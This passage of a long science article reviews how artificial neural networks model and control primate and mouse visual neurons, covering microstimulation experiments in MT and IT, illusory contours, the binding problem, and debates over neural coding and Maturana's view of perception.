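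The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs. From each photograph they made 11 images designed to raise a neuron's firing in steps, starting below its response to the original and ending above it. The next day, they showed the images to the monkey. For the adversarially trained network, the responses followed the intended steps closely, with an average correlation of 0.86 in the first monkey and 0.71 in the second. For the standard network, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.31.

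A possible reason is visible in the images. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the adversarially trained network mainly strengthened the contours of objects, including face-like curves, while the standard network mostly changed textures, such as fur.

The team used only five recording sites in each monkey and two networks, but has since extended the test to more of the leading models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes image series designed to drive a neuron to 11 chosen firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. Models that had seemed equally good at prediction again differed in how well they could control neurons. Wang, Prince and colleagues report in *A Regression Theory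 of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026) that the models that failed at control tended to change fine detail in the images, which had little effect on the neurons. Some of these models could still predict which images made by other models would work.

This can happen when two features are correlated. Let s be the strength of a contour and t the strength of a fine texture, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose their correlation in natural photographs is 0.95. A neuron responds only to the contour, at 20 + 10s spikes per second. Model A has learned this rule, while model B has learned 20 + 10t.

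| Image | s | t | Neuron | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with weak contour and texture | −1 | −1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Photograph with strong contour and texture | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Model B's image, with only texture added | 0 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Realistic image from model A, with both added | 3 | 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Model B explains about 90 per cent of the variance in the neuron's response to natural photographs, because texture nearly always accompanies the contour in them. The image synthesised from model B adds only texture. For this image, the model predicts 50 spikes per second, but the neuron stays at 20. Model B correctly predicts the neuron's response to model A's image, because that image keeps the usual relationship between the two features.

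Wang and colleagues generalise this to many features. If the regression gives a feature the wrong weight, the squared prediction error grows by the square of the mistake times the feature's variance, so even a large mistake adds little to the error when the feature hardly varies. Fine detail varies little in natural images, so its weights are especially unreliable. Synthesis follows the weights themselves, so a large wrong weight causes a large useless change in the image.

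Researchers can compare two models more directly by choosing images on which they disagree. Prince and colleagues made images that should excite a neuron according to one network and suppress it according to the other. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the measured responses. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of this approach by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who connect it to statistical methods for choosing the most informative experiment.

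### Inside a model of mouse visual cortex

Researchers can also check whether a model's internal units behave like neurons. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examines a large model that other researchers had trained to predict the activity of mouse visual cortex during natural videos. It is called a foundation model because it learned from many animals and can be adapted to new ones. Its first stage, the encoder, is a convolutional network. A recurrent stage then combines information over time, and a readout stage turns the result into predictions for individual neurons.

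The team showed the model moving gratings and flow patterns, grouped its units by their responses and compared them with recordings from the mouse retina and V1. Some units in the encoder stayed strongly active throughout and had no preference for any direction or pattern, unlike any cells in the retina. Units in the readout stage fell into many separate groups whose members responded almost identically, whereas real cells of one type vary more. The model's final predictions formed a smooth range of response types, as neurons in V1 do, but too many of the predicted responses were brief.

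The recurrent stage was the most similar to the brain. Its similarity to V1, averaged across four standard measures, was 0.53, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for the encoder layers. It also resembled the retina more than the encoder did, although the encoder, like the retina, is the first stage of processing. Even in the recurrent stage, individual units responded differently from V1 neurons in ways the standard measures did not capture.

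Bertram and colleagues conclude that the readout achieves its accuracy by combining many specialised units rather than by working as the cortex does. Good predictions from this model therefore do not justify treating its units as stand-ins for cells, and they call the model only a partial digital twin. They tested a single model with artificial patterns, so other models may be closer to the brain.

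### The debate over prediction and explanation

This gap between prediction and mechanism matters more as researchers invest in larger models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink, among others, released or began building one in 2026. In November that year, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation also requires modelling the body.

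Mineault starts from the convergence hypothesis but thinks the plateau in IT shows that it is not exactly true. If it were, better networks would become better models of the brain, and neuroscientists could simply wait for AI to improve. He argues that researchers should expect capable networks and brains to converge by default, and so should study where they differ. Those differences could reveal constraints specific to the brain and perhaps the source of its robustness.

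In August, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) had warned about a different risk. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, although the worm's nervous system did not evolve to control legs. The trained network could compensate for the wrong nervous system. A flexible regression or readout can similarly hide a vision model's faults.

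Others share the concern that good predictions can mislead. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador (2026) compares the situation to astronomy before Kepler, when astronomers used epicycles (circles moving on circles) to predict the planets' positions for a thousand years without explaining them. Zador also describes a transformer that learned to predict simulated orbits but did not discover the laws behind them. In Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, the researcher Engel reports that the models that best predicted data were sometimes the least like the system that produced them.

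Researchers have nevertheless found explanations by examining how predictive models work. Linsley and colleagues cite networks trained on recordings from the salamander retina. Units in these networks helped explain how ganglion cells anticipate the position of a moving object. Cowley's compact predictive models of V4 likewise led to specific proposals about wiring. In both cases, prediction was a first step, and the explanation came from examining the model and forming a testable hypothesis.

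The question about the body is harder to settle with current benchmarks. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes what the brain does, partly because an animal's movements determine what it senses. The comparisons with IT described here mostly use still images chosen by an experimenter, so they can test how neurons respond to a given image but not how an animal's actions affect what it sees next.

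## From feature detection to perception

A model can predict a neuron's responses without showing what the animal does with them. Suppose a neuron in a monkey's cortex fires most when dots move to the right. A researcher might make any of three claims about it:

- Its activity correlates with rightward motion.
- Later neurons use its activity to judge the direction of motion.
- Changing its activity changes what the monkey perceives.

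Recordings support only the claim about correlation. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, warn that some neurons may carry information that later stages never use. Their example comes from depth perception, which relies partly on small differences between the two eyes' images. If every bright dot in one eye's image matches a dark dot in the other's, neurons in visual cortex still respond consistently to these differences, yet people see no coherent depth. To support the other two claims, researchers have to change neural activity, as Ewert's group did in toads with electrodes and lesions.

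### Stimulating motion-sensitive cortex

More than 90 per cent of neurons in a monkey's middle temporal area (MT) prefer one direction of movement, and neighbouring neurons usually prefer the same one. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in MT that tested all three claims with one task. A monkey watched a patch of flickering dots, some percentage of which moved together in one of two opposite directions, and reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. Its threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to choose correctly 82 per cent of the time.

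The team recorded from 60 neurons while two monkeys did the task. To compare each neuron with the monkey, they calculated how often an observer could identify the direction of motion by comparing the neuron's spike count with that of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. Suppose a neuron fires 55 spikes on average for its preferred direction and 40 for the opposite one, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the observer is right 86 per cent of the time. For 76 per cent of the recorded neurons, the threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. A single MT neuron therefore carries enough information for the task, though the monkey might not use it.

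Lesions showed that the monkeys rely on MT. After the team injected a toxin into a small part of it, thresholds rose three- to eightfold for dots on the side of the visual field opposite the lesion, but didn't change for dots on the same side as the lesion. The monkey could still judge the orientation of faint, stationary stripes as well as before. But monkeys recovered from small lesions within a week, and one that lost all of MT on one side recovered partly, so other pathways can partly compensate for the loss.

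Salzman, Britten and Newsome then passed a weak current of 10 microamperes into MT on half the trials, in random order. They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it shifted the choices towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction.

The size of the shift is easiest to express in dots. A standard curve for the probability of choosing the preferred direction is

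P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a + bx + λI)])

Here x is the percentage of coherent dots, positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one. I is 1 with current and 0 without, and a, b and λ come from fitting the curve to the choices. The current has the same effect as adding λ/b per cent of coherent dots. In two of the experiments, λ/b was 7.7 and 20.1 per cent. If a is 0 and b is 0.1, a monkey that sees only random flicker chooses the preferred direction half the time without current. With current, it does so 68 per cent of the time for the smaller value of λ/b and 88 per cent for the larger.

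The current probably did not act by triggering a particular eye movement, because the positions of the lights varied from site to site. It also had little or no effect when the dots lay outside the stimulated neurons' receptive field. In one case, stimulating two sites with opposite preferences, a quarter of a millimetre apart, biased the choices in opposite directions.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating MT also speeds decisions for the preferred direction and slows decisions for the opposite one. The stimulation affected response times even on trials when the monkey did not choose the preferred direction. They suggest that later stages compare the evidence for the two directions and accumulate it until it reaches a threshold.

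These results are strong evidence that later neurons use MT's signals. They are less direct evidence about perception, because a monkey with only two possible answers cannot report whether the dots looked different or whether it merely judged them differently.

According to Cicmil and Krug, patients whose surgeons stimulate V1 usually report small spots of light at the locations expected from V1's map of the visual field. One patient reported a blue-purple colour when current passed through an electrode over a colour-sensitive area, and the same electrode later recorded the strongest response to blue-purple. Outside the early visual areas, stimulation often produces no sensation.

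### Stimulating face-selective sites

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, ran a similar test on face cells. Two macaques saw pictures mixed with varying amounts of noise, each for 54 milliseconds, and reported whether the picture showed a face. The team measured each site's selectivity as

d′ = (M_f − M_n) / √[(σ_f² + σ_n²) / 2]

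where M_f and M_n are the average responses to faces and other objects, and σ_f² and σ_n² are their variances. They counted a site as face-selective if d′ was above 1, meaning that the averages differed by more than one standard deviation.

Stimulation made the monkeys report faces significantly more often at 19 of 31 face-selective sites. It did so at only one of the 55 other sites, and that site's d′ of 0.94 was just below the cut-off. Stimulation did not make the monkeys report faces less often at any site. The effect was larger at more selective sites and where the neighbouring sites also preferred faces.

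The effect also depended on when the current was applied, in bursts of 50 milliseconds. Bursts that began 50 or 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared had a larger effect at more selective sites. When bursts began with the picture, before IT normally responds, their effect was not related to selectivity. Later stages therefore seem to use the cells' earliest responses as well as the later ones. *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons* (Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo, 2015) reports that suppressing such cells affects how well monkeys tell male faces from female ones.

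*The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* reports that stimulating face patches in macaques changed how faces, apples and cartoon houses looked to them, but left many other objects unaffected. A cell's preferred stimulus is therefore an incomplete guide to what the cell contributes to perception.

Results in people are less consistent. In one study that Cicmil and Krug review, stimulation at two-thirds of the face-selective sites either produced face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating a face area produced at most a spot of light. The electrodes lay on the surface of the brain and activated many more cells than the fine electrodes used in monkeys.

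Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tried to choose stimulation sites in IT with an artificial network. Their network places its units on a flat sheet and learns to give neighbouring units similar responses, so it can imitate the spread of current through cortex. The simulated current adds activity of

Δr = min(r₀ + γf, 200) exp(−d/L)

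to a unit at distance d from the electrode. Here r₀ is a baseline rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts pulses into spikes, and L grows with the current. At a distance of L, the added activity is 37 per cent of its value at the electrode.

The researchers matched positions on the sheet to electrodes in two macaques by comparing responses to 4,000 images. They then used the network to choose pairs of electrodes and image sequences for which stimulation should most bias the monkey's choice between two pictures. In the first experiment, predicted and measured shifts had correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 in the two monkeys, but the choices did not shift significantly overall. In the second, choices shifted significantly (p = 0.043), but the correlation with the predictions was only 0.09. The second experiment used only one monkey because the other's implant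 had deteriorated.

So no single experiment showed both that the current changed behaviour and that the model predicted the size of the change. The team also did not stimulate randomly chosen sites for comparison, so the benefit of using the model remains uncertain. The older experiments, which chose sites from the neurons' own responses, are much stronger evidence that selective cells affect an animal's reports.

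### Contours that are not there

In the simplest account of feature detection, signals travel one way, from edge detectors to shape detectors to object detectors, and each edge detector can respond only to its own small part of the image. This account does not explain illusory contours. In a figure by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, three black discs with wedges cut out seem to lie behind a white triangle, and people see the triangle's sides even where the paper is evenly white. A filter with weights of −1, 2 and −1 gives zero there, but some neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and mice respond as if an edge were present.

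In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in mouse V1 using four images. Two contained illusory bars tilted in opposite directions. The other two were made by swapping the halves of the first pair, which removed the bars.

| Image | Upper half | Lower half | Illusory bar |
|---|---|---|---|
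| Bar 1 | From bar 1 | From bar 1 | Tilted one way |
| Bar 2 | From bar 2 | From bar 2 | Tilted the other way |
| Control 1 | From bar 2 | From bar 1 | None |
| Control 2 | From bar 1 | From bar 2 | None |

Every piece of an illusory-bar image also appears in a control image, so if a neuron responds to one of the bar images and to neither control, its response must depend on how the pieces are arranged. About 4.3 per cent of neurons in the upper layers of V1 responded this way. These neurons also responded most strongly to real lines at the same angle as their illusory bar.

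These illusory-contour cells had receptive fields no larger than those of other neurons, which is evidence against their getting their selectivity from earlier cells that cover both halves of the image. The team also found no sign of the illusory bar in layer 4, where most signals from the thalamus arrive. The timing of spikes suggested that the cells receive more input from higher visual areas than other V1 neurons do. Earlier studies had found that silencing one of these areas weakens V1's response to illusory contours.

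The researchers then activated the cells directly in mice whose neurons carried light-sensitive channels, using a shaped laser beam to hit about 18 chosen cells at once while the screen showed no image. A decoder trained on responses to the four images classified the activity of other V1 neurons, all at least 50 micrometres from any target. Chance accuracy was 25 per cent. When the team stimulated cells that respond to one of the illusory bars, the decoder identified that bar on a median of 37 per cent of trials. Stimulating a similar number of cells that respond to single pieces of the figure gave results no better than chance. A few illusory-contour cells can therefore recreate part of the wider pattern in V1, a process called pattern completion.

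Shin and colleagues also report that cells that respond to single pieces, but not illusory-contour cells, produce the matching pattern in higher areas. This contrast is less convincing because the decoder's median scores were close, at 27.8 and 27.5 per cent. The test also included twice as many groups of single-piece cells, so greater statistical power could explain why only their result was significant.

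The experiment shows that nearby neurons respond to the illusory-contour cells in an orderly way. It does not show that the mice saw a bar, because it measured neural activity and not behaviour. Other studies have found that mice trained to judge the angle of real edges can also judge illusory ones. A natural next step would be to stimulate the cells while a mouse performs that task.

### Feedback and recurrence

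Artificial networks with a one-way design also have difficulty representing illusory contours. Shin and colleagues cite studies in which standard convolutional networks did not represent them, while versions with feedback loops did. A late unit in a one-way network may detect the whole triangle, but it cannot change the activity of an early edge detector.

In IT, signals from other neurons seem to influence how a response develops over time. IT neurons typically fire rapidly soon after an image appears, then slow to a steady rate. They might slow because they become fatigued or because other neurons suppress them. Dinh, Karami and colleagues (*Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT*, 2026) fitted a model of fatigue to each neuron's response to images, then drove the neurons directly with 200-millisecond pulses of light. The model predicted the responses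 to weak light but failed as the light grew stronger. The researchers conclude that interactions between neurons also contribute to the slowing. However, they infer this from the fatigue model's failure, and a better model of fatigue might account for more of the decline.

Feedback can also change how strongly a unit responds to its ordinary input. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* (Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that combine sight and sound, in which signals from later areas multiply the activity of earlier ones. If feedback multiplies activity by 1.5, a unit with an activity of 20 rises to 30, but a silent one stays at zero. Multiplication alone therefore could not make a silent edge detector respond to an illusory contour. That would require feedback that adds excitation.

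Networks that differed only in their feedback connections behaved differently. One with connections based on the human brain flexibly favoured vision over hearing, much as people do. In the journal's assessment, the gains in learning and robustness were modest, and the evidence for a general theory that predicts behaviour was incomplete. The study does not show that such feedback causes the same bias in people.

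### The binding problem

Even perfect detectors can leave a scene ambiguous. Suppose a brain has one detector each for red, green, squares and circles, and each responds to its feature anywhere in the scene.

| Scene | Red | Green | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square and green circle | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Green square and red circle | Active | Active | Active | Active |

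The detectors register every feature correctly, but their activity does not indicate which colour belongs to which shape. This is the binding problem.

One solution is to have cells that respond to combinations of features, such as red squares. MT has such cells for motion and depth. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* describes a test in which two monkeys judged the rotation of a transparent cylinder made of dots. The dots on its front and back surfaces move in opposite directions, so the direction of rotation depends on which direction of motion is in front. Stimulating MT neurons biased the monkeys' choices towards the combination of motion and depth that those neurons responded to most strongly.

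But detecting every combination of 20 colours, 20 shapes and 20 directions of movement would take 8,000 detectors, compared with 60 for the separate features. Learning a combination is also a nonlinear problem. Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues describe a neuron that should respond to red strawberries and yellow bananas but not to yellow strawberries or red bananas. Like the monkey and lever example, this is an exclusive-or task, which no weighted sum with a threshold can perform. The neuron would need an additional mechanism, such as dendrites that amplify inputs arriving together.

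Location offers another solution. If colour and shape detectors each cover a small area, red and square belong together when their detectors are active at the same place. Cells in IT have large receptive fields that may contain both objects, but attention could select one place at a time. When properties varied independently in simulations by Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han, location was always the most useful one for matching up the others. *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, 2026) presents this work alongside evidence that the brain does not keep colour and shape in separate places. Using brain scans, JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu found information about both in nearly every region they tested in the human object-recognition pathway, but generally not about particular combinations. In convolutional networks, by contrast, later layers increasingly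 encoded the combinations.

Timing is another possibility. Neurons for red and square might fire together, and neurons for green and circle might fire together at a different moment. But spikes take different times to travel along different axons. With delays between 1 and 10 milliseconds, two spikes that leave together can arrive up to 9 milliseconds apart.

Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, turn these delays into part of the solution. In their scheme, a binding neuron receives spikes from a cell for a part, such as the top edge of a square, and from a cell for the whole square. It fires only if the two spikes arrive together. This happens when the edge cell helped to make the square cell fire and the delays satisfy

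delay(edge → binding) ≈ delay(edge → square) + delay(square → binding)

For example, suppose these delays are 7, 4 and 3 milliseconds, and the edge cell fires at time zero. For simplicity, suppose also that the square cell fires as soon as its input arrives.

| Cause of the square cell's spike | Square cell fires | Edge spike reaches binding neuron | Square spike reaches binding neuron | Result |
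|---|---|---|---|---|
| This edge cell | 4 ms | 7 ms | 7 ms | Binding neuron fires |
| Other cells | 9 ms | 7 ms | 12 ms | Binding neuron stays silent |

The team simulated four layers, named after areas from V2 to the end of IT, each with 4,096 excitatory and 1,024 inhibitory neurons. Delays between excitatory neurons were random. A synapse grew stronger if its input arrived just before the receiving neuron fired, and weaker if it arrived just after. Training on many outline shapes made the neurons selective for parts of the outlines, and groups of them began to fire in repeating sequences. Some of these groups formed the three-neuron binding circuit, even though the timing of the input spikes was random.

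The model does not yet solve the problem of the red square and the green circle. Gardner and colleagues left out scenes with several objects, where the ambiguity arises. Their circuit also depends on the part helping to activate the cell for the whole. An edge does this for a square, but redness does not if the square cell responds equally to squares of any colour. An earlier paper on the theory, *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision*, uses a more suitable example, in which the letters T and L appear together and the brain has to represent which bars belong to which letter. Testing the new network on such pairs would show whether the circuits can represent two objects separately. Recordings from brains would still be needed to establish whether they contain such circuits.

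### Maturana's later view of the frog

Humberto Maturana, who co-wrote the 1959 frog study, later rejected its account of perception. He and his colleagues had assumed that an outside world contains flies and that the frog's eye sends the brain information about them. In the 1960s, Maturana worked on colour vision and could not match the activity of retinal cells to the wavelengths of light reaching the eye, but found that it corresponded better to the colours that people name. From about 1970 he argued that the nervous system is a closed network, in which activity leads only to more activity. Outside events can trigger changes in the network, but its own structure determines what those changes are. In this view, only an observer who sees both the frog and the fly can say that the frog has detected a fly, and the frog produces its own world by living and acting.

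Maturana and his student Francisco Varela illustrated this with experiments by Roger Sperry, who turned the eyes of frogs and newts upside down. When prey appeared above one of these animals, the animal struck downwards, and it never learned to correct the mistake. The connections between its retina and muscles, rather than the prey's position, determined where it struck.

The frog's selectivity supports part of this argument. A frog surrounded by motionless flies will starve, so its visual world is very different from a person's. Illusory-contour cells likewise respond to a bar that exists only as an interpretation of the image.

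Maturana's argument does not show that the frog receives no information about its surroundings. Lettvin's team changed a fibre's firing by moving a small object with a magnet, and could predict the response from what they moved. Retinal activity that does not match wavelength might still follow another external property, such as how well a surface reflects different wavelengths. Saying that Sperry's animals missed their prey also depends on where the prey actually was. An intact frog usually hits its target because its wiring matches the positions of real prey. Maturana's argument is most convincing as a warning against describing an animal's detectors in human categories.

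### Can the brain read a neural code?

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron encodes a feature if its firing rate varies with that feature. Brette (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that such a correlation need not serve the brain as a code. An experimenter can decode a firing rate because they know what they varied and what they kept fixed, but the spikes do not contain this information.

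An example with two V1 neurons shows the difficulty. Neuron A prefers vertical bars, and neuron B prefers bars tilted 20 degrees from vertical. Each neuron's firing rate is 0.8 times the contrast (in per cent) for a bar at the neuron's preferred angle and 0.5 times the contrast for a bar at the other angle.

| Bar | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, 50% contrast | 40 | 25 |
| Tilted, 80% contrast | 40 | 64 |

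An experimenter who always uses 50 per cent contrast can infer from A's 40 spikes per second that the bar is vertical. The same inference is not possible for a later neuron that receives only A's spikes, because those spikes alone don't specify the contrast.

Brette also objects to describing perception as a chain in which one stage encodes the world and the next decodes it, because causation in the brain is circular. Spikes lead to movements, movements change what the eye receives, and later areas influence earlier ones. He concludes that the coding metaphor cannot be a valid basis for theories of brain function.

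Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that Brette misdescribes the causal claims that researchers make when they analyse a system in terms of codes. They argue that breaking a complex system into parts and describing what each contributes is coherent and essential for building models of the brain. Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, accepts that a code would be a poor explanation if it needed someone inside the head to read it. But he thinks Alan Turing's theory of computation already offers an alternative, since a computation can transform signals without anyone interpreting them. In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentaries, Brette maintains his criticism and describes the coding view as a "bureaucratic model of the brain".

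The table shows a partial answer to the problem of the single neuron. Neuron A responds equally to the two bars but neuron B does not, so a later cell that compares their responses can tell the angles apart without a separate measurement of contrast. The stimulation experiments in MT also show that later stages respond to direction-selective cells in a way that fits those cells' tuning, so the monkey's brain uses the correlation between their firing and the direction of motion for that task.

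Brette's objection still applies to how the monkey learned to use it. The researchers taught the animals which two directions to expect and rewarded them for looking at the matching light, so training supplied much of the context that the spikes lack. Outside the laboratory, an animal has to learn or inherit the connection between its neurons' activity and the things it can act on, and a tuning curve does not explain how.
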